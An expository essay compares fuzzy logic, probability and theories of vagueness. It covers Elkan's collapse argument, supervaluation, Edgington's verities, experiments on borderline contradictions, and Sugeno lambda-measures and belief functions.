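"Not (A and not B)" and "B or (not A and not B)" are both ways of writing "if A, then B". A revised version of *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1994) proves that if the two always have the same degree, then for any A and B, the degree of B equals either the degree of A or 1 minus the degree of A. If A has degree 0, B must therefore have degree 0 or 1.

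The proof is valid, but fuzzy logicians have no reason to accept the equivalence. Let A be "the chip is blue", with degree 0, and let B be "the chip is red", with degree 0.6. The first statement has degree 1. The second statement reduces to "red or not red", because "not A" is fully true, and so has degree 0.6. The equivalence therefore includes excluded middle as a special case, and anyone who rejects excluded middle must also reject the equivalence.

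The magazine *IEEE Expert* printed fifteen responses with the 1994 version, and several made this objection. Dubois, Prade and Philippe Smets gave a counterexample like the one above, and Enrique Ruspini concluded that Elkan had shown only that fuzzy logic and classical logic are different systems. Dubois and Prade had already proved a similar result for all continuous truth-functional connectives. If a finite collection of statements obeys every classical law under such connectives, each statement must have the value 0 or 1.

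Elkan answered that people who give up excluded middle must also give up other equivalences that don't look much like it. A programmer simplifying a set of fuzzy rules could easily use one of these by accident. This is a fair warning, although many familiar laws still hold under Zadeh's rules, including the distributive laws and double negation.

Elkan also pointed out that switching to intuitionistic logic, which rejects excluded middle, does not prevent the collapse. Intuitionistic logic still accepts "not (A and not A)", but under Zadeh's rules this statement has degree 0.6 for the chip. This is because, by Gaines's equation, giving up excluded middle means giving up non-contradiction too if "not A" has the value 1 − *v*(A) and inclusion-exclusion holds.

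Elkan's equivalence can hold in other fuzzy systems. Trillas and Alsina (2001), in *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered*, find that the main loss is De Morgan's laws, which connect "and" with "or" through "not". For example, we can use the product for "and", 1 − *x* for "not" and Łukasiewicz's strong "or". If A has degree *a* and B has degree *b*, the first statement in the equivalence has degree 1 − *a*(1 − *b*). The second has degree *b* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is equal to the first. With "orange" at 0.7 for A and "red" at 0.6 for B, both are 0.72. This system keeps intermediate degrees and gives "red or not red" degree 1. But it also gives "red or red" degree 1, as we would expect from the general proof.

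### Degrees of belief and degrees of truth

Another response, by Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, describes a passenger, John Doe, whose plane has crashed in a remote place. Nobody knows whether anyone survived, so "John Doe is alive" and "John Doe is dead" each get 0.5. Under Zadeh's rules, "John Doe is both dead and alive" also gets 0.5, which is absurd. DeSilva and Attikiouzel conclude that a program that reasons as people do must use probability.

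The example shows that Zadeh's rules are wrong for this 0.5. But this 0.5 is a credence, because it expresses uncertainty about a passenger who is in fact either alive or dead. The example therefore doesn't show that the same rules are wrong for a chip whose colour is in plain view.

In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, Dubois and Prade trace the long controversy to this confusion. They argue that degrees of belief cannot be truth-functional, although degrees of truth usually are. Critics of fuzzy logic test its rules on uncertain facts and find contradictions. Some of its defenders have invited this criticism by treating the rules as a general method for handling uncertainty. De Finetti had already distinguished the two kinds of degree in the 1930s.

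Belief isn't truth-functional even when it has no degrees. If someone knows only that a sealed envelope holds either a red or an orange chip, they believe "red or orange" but neither "red" nor "orange". They also don't believe "red or red". Joining two statements they don't believe with "or" can therefore produce a statement they believe or one they don't. According to Dubois and Prade, any theory that makes belief truth-functional either allows only the values 0 and 1 or can express very little.

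Elkan's watermelon example is less clear. He defines a watermelon as a melon that is red inside and green outside, and considers a melon for which the evidence of a red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence of a green outside has strength 0.8. Taking the minimum gives "watermelon" a strength of 0.5. Elkan objects that the result should be higher because the two clues reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets correctly reply that probability would not allow a higher number either, because the melon can't be more likely to be both red inside and green outside than to be red inside. But Elkan is also right about the clues, since finding a green skin should make a red inside more likely. The 0.5 should therefore not stay fixed once the skin is taken into account.

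Elkan also doubts that belief and truth are always easy to separate. The degree to which a height of 1.80 m counts as tall might be the probability that someone would call a person of that height tall. This resembles Gaines's population, and the number could obey either set of rules, depending on how people answer. Dubois and Prade's distinction is enough to dismiss the John Doe example as an objection to degrees of truth, but it does not prove that degrees of truth for vague statements should be truth-functional. Dubois and Prade claim only that such degrees usually are.

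### Fuzzy statements about ordinary events

Logicians can use both probabilities and degrees of truth in one system if they keep them in separate layers. The Czech logician Petr Hájek and colleagues introduced such logics in 1995. The inner layer contains ordinary statements about events, such as "the coin lands heads", and obeys classical logic. The outer layer contains statements such as "heads is probable", whose degree of truth is defined as the probability of heads. Łukasiewicz's connectives combine the outer statements.

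For a fair coin, "heads is probable" and "tails is probable" each have degree 0.5. The position of "and" or "or" then makes a difference:

| Statement | Degree |
|---|---|
| "Heads or tails" is probable | 1 |
| Heads is probable or tails is probable (maximum) | 0.5 |
| "Heads and tails" is probable | 0 |
| Heads is probable and tails is probable (minimum) | 0.5 |

Excluded middle holds for the events in the inner layer, and truth-functionality holds for the statements about their probabilities in the outer layer. Neither layer has to satisfy both requirements, so the impossibility proof does not apply. The outer layer can also express additivity. If A and B are exclusive, "'A or B' is probable" has the same degree as "A is probable" and "B is probable" joined by the strong "or". The strong "or" adds the two degrees and caps the sum at 1, which the probabilities of exclusive events never exceed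 when added.

It is partly a convention to call an event with probability 0.2 "probable" to degree 0.2, since most people would call it improbable. The fuzzy connectives also don't let us say more about probabilities. *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko, 2026) reports a proof that these logics have the same expressive power as an earlier kind of probabilistic logic, developed by Ronald Fagin and colleagues. The case for the fuzzy version is that its notation and axioms are simpler.

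Flaminio and colleagues use a two-layer logic to look for explanations of observed frequencies. In their example, a town's incomplete weather records show that at least 20% of days were both cold and rainy, and they want to find probabilities for sunny and warm days that would explain this. Their list of possible explanations has to include the probability of "sunny and warm" separately, because the probabilities of "sunny" and "warm" don't determine it.

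*Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) extends the method to what agents know and do. In one example, bidder A wonders whether bidder B knows that an item at auction is rare. The statement "if 0.7, then it is probable that B knows" is fully true if A assigns a probability of at least 0.7 to B knowing. If A assigns only 0.6, Łukasiewicz's implication gives the statement degree 0.9, so it means that the probability is not much less than 0.7. A further operator turns the statement into the sharp claim that the probability is at least 0.7, which is false when the probability is 0.6.

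In this logic, "knows" can appear in either layer. "It is probable that B knows the item is rare" is about the probability of an event, B's knowing. "B knows that rain is probable" is a graded statement, and its degree is the lowest probability of rain in any situation that B can't rule out. Suppose there are two such situations, in which the probability of rain is 0.3 and 0.8. The statement then has degree 0.3. The probability of no rain is 0.7 in the first situation and 0.2 in the second, so "B knows that no rain is probable" has degree 0.2. The two degrees sum to only 0.5, although the probabilities of rain and no rain sum to one in each situation.

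## Whether statements about borderline cases obey excluded middle

People disagree about whether "red or not red" is true of a chip whose colour lies between red and orange, although everyone accepts "heads or not heads" for a coin toss. Suppose "red" gets 0.6 for this chip. If that number behaves like a probability, "red or not red" gets 1. Under Zadeh's rules it gets only 0.6, the larger of the values for "red" and "not red". Both results follow mathematically from their rules, but which rules suit vague words depends on how those words work.

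Burnett and Sutton (2020) note in *Vagueness and Natural Language Semantics* that learning that a man is exactly 5 ft 11 in does not settle whether he is tall. The American philosopher Charles Peirce wrote in 1902 that such uncertainty arises because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), not because the interpreter is ignorant.

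### Fine's blob

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, considers a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, meaning neither true nor false. "The blob is pink and pink" is equivalent to "the blob is pink", so it is indefinite too. But "the blob is pink and red" seems plainly false, because nothing can be both. Both compounds join two indefinite statements but differ in truth value, so "and" can't be truth-functional. Neither can "or". If every shade in the relevant range is either pink or red, "the blob is pink or red" is true, while "the blob is pink or pink" is still indefinite.

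Replacing "indefinite" with a range of degrees doesn't help. If "pink" and "red" both have degree 0.5, the minimum rule gives 0.5 to both "pink and red" and "pink and pink", and Łukasiewicz's strong "and" gives 0 to both. The conflict has the same form as the one in the earlier proof about "A or A" and "A or not A". Fine also gives a reason to think that ordinary words behave in the way that conflicts with truth-functional rules.

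The reason is that vague words can be logically connected even where neither clearly applies. Suppose the blob is also a borderline case of "small". Then "pink and small" is indefinite, although "pink and red" is false. We could make the words more precise so that the blob was both pink and small, but not so that it was both pink and red. Fine calls this "penumbral connection". It also explains why "all pretenders to the throne are the rightful monarch" is false even if each of several pretenders is a borderline case, since there can be only one rightful monarch.

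A defender of the minimum rule can say that "pink and red" is half true of the blob rather than plainly false. Fine offers little argument against this, and Ripley (2011) remarks in *Contradictions at the borders* that Fine dismisses in a single sentence the idea that "pink and not pink" might be anything but false.

### Truth on every acceptable boundary

Fine's own theory uses van Fraassen's method of supervaluations. A vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, and false if it is false on every such way. Otherwise it is neither.

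*The Psychology of Vagueness* (Alxatib and Pelletier, 2011) illustrates the method with three acceptable cut-offs for "tall": 177, 180 and 182 cm. By every cut-off, "tall" is true of someone who is 185 cm and false of someone who is 170 cm. Someone who is 179 cm is tall by the first cut-off but not by the other two, so "tall" is neither true nor false of this person. But by each cut-off the person is either tall or not tall, so "tall or not tall" is true and "tall and not tall" is false. Excluded middle and non-contradiction therefore hold, but bivalence fails. Fine thinks it would be pedantic to deny that a sentence is true when it is true whichever precise meaning we choose.

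Under supervaluationism, "There is a number of grains at which removing one destroys the heap" is true, because every acceptable cut-off for "heap" is at some exact number of grains. Yet no statement that names the number is true, which makes this consequence hard to accept. Supervaluationists reply that "red or not red" is true of a borderline case in the same way, without either part being true.

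Another difficulty is that "acceptable" is also vague. A cut-off of 200 cm for "tall" is clearly too high and 160 cm is clearly too low, but there is no obvious point at which cut-offs become acceptable. Supervaluationists can apply their method to "acceptable" as well, and then to the words they use to describe that step, but this process has no natural stopping point.

The method also changes some rules of reasoning, although it keeps every logical truth of classical logic. In classical logic, whenever one statement follows from another, the corresponding "if" statement is true, but this doesn't always hold under the method. "He is definitely tall" follows from "he is tall", because it is true on all acceptable cut-offs whenever "he is tall" is. But "if he is tall, he is definitely tall" is not true of the person who measures 179 cm.

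### Edgington's verities

Supervaluation treats all borderline cases alike, although some chips are much closer to clear cases of red than others. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed degrees, which she calls verities, that capture this difference and still obey the axioms of probability. The verity of a statement is how close it is to being clearly true, so a clear truth has verity 1 and a clear falsehood has 0. If "red" has verity 0.6 for a chip, "not red" has 0.4, "red or not red" has 1 and "red and not red" has 0.

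A verity is a degree of truth, not a credence, but verities combine like probabilities, so the verities of a compound's parts don't determine the verity of the whole. Suppose a man is drifting off to sleep, and at some moment "he is awake" and "he is asleep" each have the value 0.5. Timothy Williamson used this example against the minimum rule, which gives "he is awake and he is asleep" the value 0.5. With verities, the conjunction can have the value 0, because the two states exclude each other.

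Edgington applies her account mainly to the heap paradox, which has the same form as the puzzle of the bald man. If 10,000 grains of sand make a heap, so do 9,999, and so on down to no grains at all. Every step seems true and the reasoning seems valid, but the conclusion is false.

With verities, we can accept the reasoning of the heap argument and still reject its conclusion. *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto, 2025) explains the rule that Edgington uses. In a valid argument, the conclusion can't fall short of verity 1 by more than the combined shortfall of the premises. If two premises each have verity 0.9, a conclusion that follows from them has verity at least 0.8. If the heap argument has 10,000 steps, each with verity 0.9999, their shortfalls of 0.0001 add up to 1, so the conclusion can have verity 0.

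Iacona and Iaquinto compare this with a lottery of 1,000 tickets. For each ticket, the statement that it will lose is very likely to be true. Together, these 1,000 statements imply that all the tickets will lose, which is certainly false. Someone who accepts each statement as highly probable doesn't have to accept them all together.

Gaines's treatment of the bald man used the same arithmetic, which is valid for both probabilities and degrees of truth. The two differ on the claim that all 10,000 steps are true. This claim and the true starting point imply a false conclusion, so the claim must have verity 0. Suppose instead that "*n* grains make a heap" has degree of truth *n*/10,000. With Łukasiewicz's implication, each step has degree 0.9999, and the minimum rule gives the same degree to the claim that all the steps are true. That claim is then almost perfectly true, even though it leads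 to the absurd conclusion. Łukasiewicz's strong "and" avoids this result by adding the steps' shortfalls from 1, which gives the claim degree 0.

We can also write each step with only Zadeh's "not" and "and", as "it is not the case that *n* grains make a heap and *n* − 1 grains do not". For 5,000 grains, the two claims joined by "and" have degrees 0.5 and 0.5001, so the step is only half true. This seems too low, because the step is no less convincing here than at the start of the series.

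If "all the steps are true" has verity 0, its negation has verity 1, so it is perfectly true that some single grain makes the difference. Someone who rejected supervaluation because of this consequence will object to verities too.

### Why verities might be additive

Edgington did not explain what determines verities or why they should obey the axioms of probability. Decock and Douven (2017) argue that verities come from how our concepts relate to each other. Their account builds on work by the linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee and uses a spatial theory of concepts, in which similar colours lie close together in a space and a colour word covers a region of it. This could lead to additivity if there are many reasonable ways of dividing the space into regions, and the verity of "this shade is red" is the share of those divisions that put the shade in the red region. Each division puts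 the shade in exactly one region, so the shares for all the colours sum to one.

Iacona and Iaquinto get the same structure by adding weights to supervaluation. Each precise reading of a word has a weight for how acceptable it is, and the weights sum to 1. The degree of truth of a statement is the total weight of the readings that make it true. Suppose the cut-offs for "tall" are 177, 180 and 182 cm, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For someone who measures 179 cm, "tall" has degree 0.6 and "not tall" has degree 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Every reading makes one or the other true, so "tall or not tall" has degree 1. In general, if no reading makes both A and B true, the degree of "A or B" is the sum of their degrees, because no reading is counted twice.

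Additivity here depends on the decision to add up weights. Ordinary supervaluation uses the same readings but doesn't add up weights. If we give a statement 1 when every reading makes it true and 0 otherwise, "tall" and "not tall" both get 0 for the 179 cm person, but "tall or not tall" gets 1. The certainty scale gives the same values for the sealed chip of unknown origin. Precise readings that each obey classical logic therefore guarantee excluded middle but not additivity.

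Williamson objected to degrees of this kind because they seem to misrepresent comparisons. If David is braver than Saul, "David is brave" should be truer than "Saul is brave". But then "Saul is brave" can't be fully true, even though two people can both be clearly brave when one is braver than the other. Iacona and Iaquinto reply that "braver" doesn't have to mean "more truly brave". A person 2.00 m tall is taller than a person 1.99 m tall, but both are tall by every acceptable cut-off.

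### Smith's degrees and Williamson's sharp boundary

The philosopher Nicholas Smith, who defends truth-functional degrees, holds that a tiny difference between two chips can make only a tiny difference to how true "red" is of them. A sharp boundary would violate this principle, because "red" would switch from true to false between two neighbouring chips in a gradual series. The principle is a good reason to accept degrees of truth, but it doesn't favour truth-functional ones, since the verities of neighbouring chips can be just as close.

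Smith replies to Fine that fuzzy logic has many more operations than the minimum and maximum. Someone who finds "pink and red" plainly false could be using the strong "and", while someone who finds "pink and pink" no less true than "pink" could be using the minimum. This reply explains each judgement separately, but it also needs an account of when speakers use which "and".

Smith also distinguishes being a law of logic from being fully true. Smith defines an argument as valid if its conclusion has degree at least 0.5 whenever all its premises have degrees above 0.5. Under Zadeh's rules, these are exactly the arguments that are valid in classical logic. "Red or not red" never has a degree below 0.5, so excluded middle counts as a law even though some instances are only half true.

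Williamson rejects degrees of truth and gaps between true and false. On his view, epistemicism, "heap" has a boundary at an exact number of grains, but nobody can know the number. A pile just above the boundary looks the same as one with a single grain fewer, so observers have the same evidence for both. Bivalence and excluded middle then hold for every vague statement, and a number such as 0.6 can only measure someone's uncertainty.

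Williamson supports this view by arguing that denying bivalence leads to a contradiction. Suppose "the chip is red" is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the chip is not red, and since it is not false, the chip is not "not red", which is a contradiction. This argument won't convince someone who thinks that some statements are neither true nor false and that their negations aren't true either, because they will reject the step from "it is not true that the chip is red" to "the chip is not red". Epistemicism also has to explain how our loose use of a word like "heap" could determine the exact number of grains needed to make one.

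The theories give these values for the borderline chip:

| Theory | "Red" | "Red or not red" | "Red and not red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zadeh's rules | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Supervaluation | Neither true nor false | True | False |
| Verities | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Epistemicism | True or false, but nobody can know which | True | False |

### Experiments on borderline cases

When Fine wrote, philosophers relied on their own sense of which sentences sounded false. According to Ripley, as late as 2008 Smith listed ten kinds of sentence for which there were no clear data on what ordinary speakers think.

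*On the psychology of vague predicates* (Bonini, Osherson, Viale and Williamson, 1999) reports early experiments on simple statements, using questionnaires given to 652 students at Italian universities. One group gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and another gave the greatest height that makes it false. In the first study, the averages were 178.30 cm and 167.22 cm, a gap of about 11 cm. Other versions of the question also produced a gap, including some that didn't mention truth or falsity.

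Bonini and colleagues attribute the gap to people's ignorance of a sharp boundary. People who would rather leave out a correct case than include a wrong one will name only heights they feel sure about. But supervaluation also predicts a gap. The gap is hard to explain under subvaluation, which counts a statement as true if at least one acceptable reading makes it true. Borderline men would then be both tall and not tall, so the two ranges should overlap. The experiment can't decide between probability and the minimum rule because it included no questions about compound statements.

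Alxatib and Pelletier did ask about them. They showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5 ft 4 in to 6 ft 6 in. For each man, the students marked four statements "true", "false" or "can't tell". These were the answers for the man who was 5 ft 11 in:

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
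| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

The last statement tests excluded middle most directly, because in classical logic it is equivalent to denying "he is tall or not tall". More than half of the students accepted it. The third statement violates non-contradiction, and more students accepted it than rejected it. Taken at face value, these answers count against verities, supervaluation and epistemicism. Students also rarely answered "can't tell", which counts against the idea that people see borderline cases as a matter of ignorance.

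But the answers don't fit the minimum rule either. If we treat the share of "true" answers as a degree of truth, "not tall" has degree 0.25, so "tall and not tall" can't exceed 0.25, but its share was 0.447. Probability and every t-norm set the same limit. Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", only one marked both "tall" and "not tall" as true, while 11 marked both as false.

Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people interpret "tall" differently depending on the sentence. In a simple statement, people take it in the strong sense of "tall on every acceptable reading", because speakers normally intend to be informative. The strong sense would make "tall and not tall" trivially false, so people take that sentence in a weaker sense, to mean that the man is a borderline case, tall on some readings and not tall on others. If this is correct, people who accept "tall and not tall"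 are not accepting a real contradiction, and each acceptable reading can still obey classical logic. The explanation fits the odd pattern of answers well, but it assumes that every vague word has two meanings.

Ripley measured how strongly people agree with such sentences by showing 149 students at the University of North Carolina a slide with seven pairs of a circle and a square, ranging from far apart to touching. Each student rated one sentence, such as "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", for every pair on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average rating was low for the clear cases at both ends and peaked at 4.1 for the third pair.

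Averaging lowered this peak toward 4, the middle of the scale, because the students disagreed about which pair was the borderline case. Each student's own highest rating was 5.3 on average, and more than half of them gave at least one 6 or 7. These individual ratings fit Zadeh's rules less well than the average does, since under those rules "near and not near" is never more than half true. A fuzzy theorist could reply that people also use 7 for half-true sentences, but would then need a better way to measure half-truth. People who reject all contradictions would be expected to give every pair a 1, and only 14 of the 149 students did.

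The students may have taken "near" in a different sense each time it occurred. To test this, Ripley also used shorter sentences that contain the word only once, such as "the circle both is and isn't near the square". Agreement was about the same. This rules out a change of meaning between two occurrences of the word, but people could still shift their standard between judging that the circle is near and judging that it isn't. Ripley instead defends a theory on which borderline statements are both true and false, though that theory has to explain why agreement was not higher.

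Sauerland, in *Vagueness in language*, reopened the case against fuzzy logic in 2011 because of findings like these. If people do not regard "A and not A" as false, Fine's argument needs a different test. Sauerland asked people to rate the truth of two borderline statements, A and B, and of various compounds on a scale from 0 to 100. Bob van Tiel gives the average ratings in Snippets' *Special issue in honor of Uli Sauerland* (2019). A got 45, "not A" 46, B 42 and "not B" 47. The minimum rule then makes the following predictions:

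| Statement | Average rating | Prediction of the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| A and not A | 43 | 45 |
| B and not B | 47 | 42 |
| A and not B | 43 | 45 |
| B and not A | 26 | 42 |

Sauerland concludes that "and" is not truth-functional, because "A and not A" was rated much higher than "B and not A" although A and B seemed about equally true. Van Tiel objects that the rating of 26 for "B and not A" is surprising on any theory, since "A and not B" was rated as expected, and that the minimum rule predicts the ratings of the two contradictions, "A and not A" and "B and not B", almost perfectly. Those two ratings are a bigger problem for verities, because a contradiction has verity 0. The ratings of each statement and its negation add up to 91 and 89, fairly close to the 100 that fuzzy degrees and verities both require.

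Van Tiel then ran a larger experiment in which 288 people judged sentences about circles of varying size and redness. The minimum rule predicted the answers well for sentences such as "the circle is big and not red" (a correlation of 0.81), but poorly for contradictions such as "the circle is big and not big" (0.24). The rule's better performance on logically unrelated words supports Fine's point that connections between words matter. But giving contradictions a value of 0 doesn't explain why people are willing to accept them.

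People's judgements can fit a fuzzy rule well even if truth does not come in degrees. Kalvelyte tested sentences such as "all of the students are tall" and found that Gödel logic, in which such a sentence is as true as its least true instance, predicted people's judgements better than product or Łukasiewicz logic. For the tested sentences, however, Gödel logic is equivalent to a probabilistic version of Williamson's theory. For example, if "tall" has one unknown cut-off, all the students are tall exactly when the shortest one is, so both statements have the same probability.

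Probability can also help explain why people accept contradictions. In a model by Égré, people perceive heights with random error and compare them with a personal standard, which shifts between "tall" and "clearly tall". Égré uses the model to derive how often people accept "tall and not tall" from how they judge each part.

These results describe how people use sentences, and every theory needs a further assumption to explain them. The experiments weaken Fine's appeal to obviousness, because many speakers don't find "tall and not tall" obviously false. But they don't establish Zadeh's rules, which don't fit the same data.

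### Degrees of truth for Bayesians

Bayesians hold that credences should obey the axioms of probability and be updated on new evidence by Bayes's theorem. In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this approach wrongly assumes that every statement is either true or false. "There is a grocery store 500 metres from my house" may be roughly true but not exactly true. If the only water in a refrigerator is in the cells of an eggplant, "There is water in the refrigerator" is true in one sense but false for someone who wants a drink. Ngo concluded that we need values between true and false and should judge whole models of the world rather than single statements.

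One critic replied that these examples show how meaning depends on context. A single degree of truth for "there is water in the refrigerator" would hide the important question of what the speaker means by "water". In the grocery store example, the useful number is the size of the error in metres. A Bayesian can treat the intended meaning as another unknown and assign probabilities to the possible interpretations. Some of this uncertainty may remain even when every physical fact is known.

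Ngo answered that there may be no intended meaning to discover. Someone who predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count as extinct. This is a good objection to treating the meaning as a hidden fact, but not to weighted supervaluation, which can assign weights to several interpretations without assuming that one of them is correct.

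In a later review of the essay, Ngo still defended its main claim about models but regretted opening with degrees of truth, and judged most formal accounts of them "pretty useless". Ngo also gave a new argument against treating vagueness as uncertainty. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it is exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. If "the Earth is a sphere" had probability 0.8, then "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre" would need a probability of at least 0.8. But it is clearly false, because the Earth has mountains.

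This example is just as difficult for Łukasiewicz's logic. If "the Earth is a sphere" has degree 0.8 and "if the Earth is a sphere, all points on its surface are equally far from its centre" has degree 1, the conclusion must have degree at least 0.8. The natural solution is that "sphere" has a loose sense in the first premise and a strict one in the second. In the loose sense, the points on a sphere's surface need not all be equally far from its centre, and in the strict sense, the Earth is not a sphere. No single sense makes both premises true, so the argument does not support its conclusion.

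## Monotone measures that are not additive

Suppose a sealed envelope holds a chip that is either clearly red or clearly orange. Because the chip is not a borderline case, "red" and "orange" form a partition, and anyone who assigns them numbers that don't sum to one must give up additivity.

A monotone measure *g* only has to give the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1, and never give a larger event a smaller value. For the chip, 0.5 for "red" and 0.2 for "orange" meet these conditions, but so do 0.9 and 0.9. Over a partition of *n* events, the values can sum to anything from 0 to *n*. People who use monotone measures therefore usually replace additivity with another rule.

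### Duals, superadditivity and subadditivity

Every monotone measure has a dual, which gives each event A the value 1 − *g*(not A). If "red" has 0.5 and "orange" has 0.2, the dual gives "red" 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and "orange" 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The dual of the dual is the original measure. The certainty and plausibility scales for the chip of unknown origin are duals of each other. *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories* (Dubois, 2019) measures ignorance about an event as its plausibility minus its certainty. This difference is 1 for each colour of the chip of unknown origin, and 0.3 for each colour when the values are 0.5 and 0.2.

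A probability is its own dual, because P(A) = 1 − P(not A). But with three outcomes, a measure can be its own dual without being a probability. Suppose the chip could also be yellow, and a measure gives 0 to each single colour and 1 to any two colours together, such as "red or orange". Each event's value and its complement's value sum to one, but the values of the three colours sum to 0, so the measure is not additive.

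A measure is superadditive if *g*(A or B) is at least *g*(A) + *g*(B) whenever A and B are exclusive, and subadditive if it is at most that sum. Over a partition, the values of a superadditive measure therefore sum to at most 1, and those of a subadditive measure to at least 1, as can be shown by joining the events one at a time. Every monotone measure on two outcomes is superadditive or subadditive, but a measure on three may be neither. Suppose the outcomes are "red", "orange" and "yellow", with values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and "red or orange" has 0.5. The measure is not subadditive, because 0.5 is more than 0.1 + 0.1, and not superadditive, because all three together have 1, which is less than 0.5 + 0.8.

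Monotone measures can describe things other than uncertainty. Chiţescu (2015), in *Why λ-additive (fuzzy) measures?*, interprets superadditivity as cooperation and subadditivity as mutual inhibition. If *g* is the share of a job that a group of workers can finish in a day, *g* is superadditive when the workers help each other and subadditive when they get in each other's way. When *g* describes evidence, superadditivity means that some evidence can support "red or orange" without supporting either colour on its own.

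### Sugeno's λ-measures

In his 1974 thesis, Sugeno replaced the addition rule with a formula that has one extra term. For exclusive events A and B,

*g*(A or B) = *g*(A) + *g*(B) + *λg*(A)*g*(B),

where *λ* is a fixed number above −1. The measure is superadditive if *λ* is positive, subadditive if it is negative, and a probability if it is 0. The lower limit protects monotonicity. The last two terms equal *g*(B) × (1 + *λg*(A)), and if *λ* were below −1 this could be negative, so that adding B to A would lower the value.

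For the chip, "red or orange" must have the value 1. With 0.5 for "red" and 0.2 for "orange", this means 1 = 0.7 + 0.1*λ*, so *λ* = 3. The dual is also a λ-measure, with parameter −*λ*/(1 + *λ*) = −0.75. Its values are 0.8 for "red" and 0.5 for "orange", so the formula again gives "red or orange" the value 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

With more outcomes, *λ* has to satisfy

(1 + *λg*₁)(1 + *λg*₂)…(1 + *λgₙ*) = 1 + *λ*,

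where *g*₁ to *gₙ* are the values of the single outcomes. Chiţescu (2015), in *Non additive (fuzzy) measures. Non linear (fuzzy) integrals*, reports that exactly one suitable *λ* exists if all these values are strictly between 0 and 1. The values of the single outcomes then determine the whole measure. Ten outcomes take ten numbers, only one more than a probability needs.

A λ-measure is closer to a probability than it looks. The formula implies that

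1 + *λg*(A or B) = (1 + *λg*(A)) × (1 + *λg*(B)).

Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so log(1 + *λg*) is additive. Dividing it by log(1 + *λ*) gives the certain event the value 1, and the result is a probability. For the chip,

- "red" gets log(2.5)/log(4) = 0.66,
- "orange" gets log(1.6)/log(4) = 0.34.

The same conversion, with *λ* = −0.75, also turns the dual's 0.8 and 0.5 into 0.66 and 0.34. The measure and its dual are therefore the same probability on two scales, and they rank all events in the same order.

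With only two outcomes, this result is trivial because, as Chiţescu points out, many increasing functions turn such a pair of values into a pair that sums to one. The result is more informative with three or more outcomes, because the same function has to work for every event. Not every rescaled probability is a *λ*-measure. If we square the probabilities of a fair die, one face gets 1/36, two faces together get 4/36 and three get 9/36. Joining two single faces would require *λ* = 72, but joining a single face to a pair would require *λ* = 36.

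λ-measures are rescaled probabilities, yet people use them to go beyond probability. In *Why Sugeno λ-Measures*, Nguyen, Kreinovich and colleagues call the success of λ-measures "somewhat paradoxical" and explain it by the speed of computation. Sugeno's formula uses only addition and multiplication, which computers do very fast, whereas converting to probabilities and back takes logarithms and exponentials. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, among rescaled probabilities, only λ-measures and a slightly larger family have a rule for "or" that uses only the four operations of arithmetic. They also suggest to sceptics that *g* may be an expert's biased estimate of a probability, and that calculating with the biased numbers can be quicker than correcting them first.

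Chiţescu argues similarly that the rule for combining the values of exclusive events under a rescaled probability must be Sugeno's formula if the rule is a polynomial, does not depend on the events' order, and leaves a value unchanged when the other event has the value 0. Both results explain why the formula is convenient, but the gain in speed may be small. A program could instead convert the values of single outcomes to probabilities once, add those as needed, and convert only the final answers back.

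### Belief functions

Suppose someone draws the envelope at random from a box of 100. Fifty envelopes are labelled "red", 20 are labelled "orange", and 30 have labels too smudged to read. All the readable labels are correct. The probability is then 0.5 that the label guarantees a red chip, 0.2 that it guarantees an orange one, and 0.3 that it leaves the colour open.

These three numbers are masses. A mass function gives non-negative numbers to events, with a total of 1 and nothing for the impossible event. The mass of "red or orange" is 0.3, although its probability is 1, because a mass measures only the evidence that supports an event and nothing more specific. Two other numbers follow for each event A:

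- The belief in A is the total mass of the events inside A, which is the evidence that guarantees A.
- The plausibility of A is the total mass of the events that overlap A, which is the evidence compatible with A.

"Red" has belief 0.5 and plausibility 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. "Orange" has belief 0.2 and plausibility 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The plausibility of "red" is also 1 minus the belief in "orange", because belief and plausibility are duals. If every label were readable, all the mass would be on single colours, and belief and plausibility would both equal the probability.

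The two beliefs sum to only 0.7, which ordinary probability can explain. Dubois, Godo and Prade (2023), in *An elementary belief function logic*, treat the belief in A as the probability that A is certain given the evidence. "Red is certain" and "orange is certain" are exclusive but not exhaustive, because the label may leave the colour open. That third possibility has probability 0.3, which brings the total to 1. Belief is therefore not additive over the colours, but it comes from a probability that is additive over states of the evidence.

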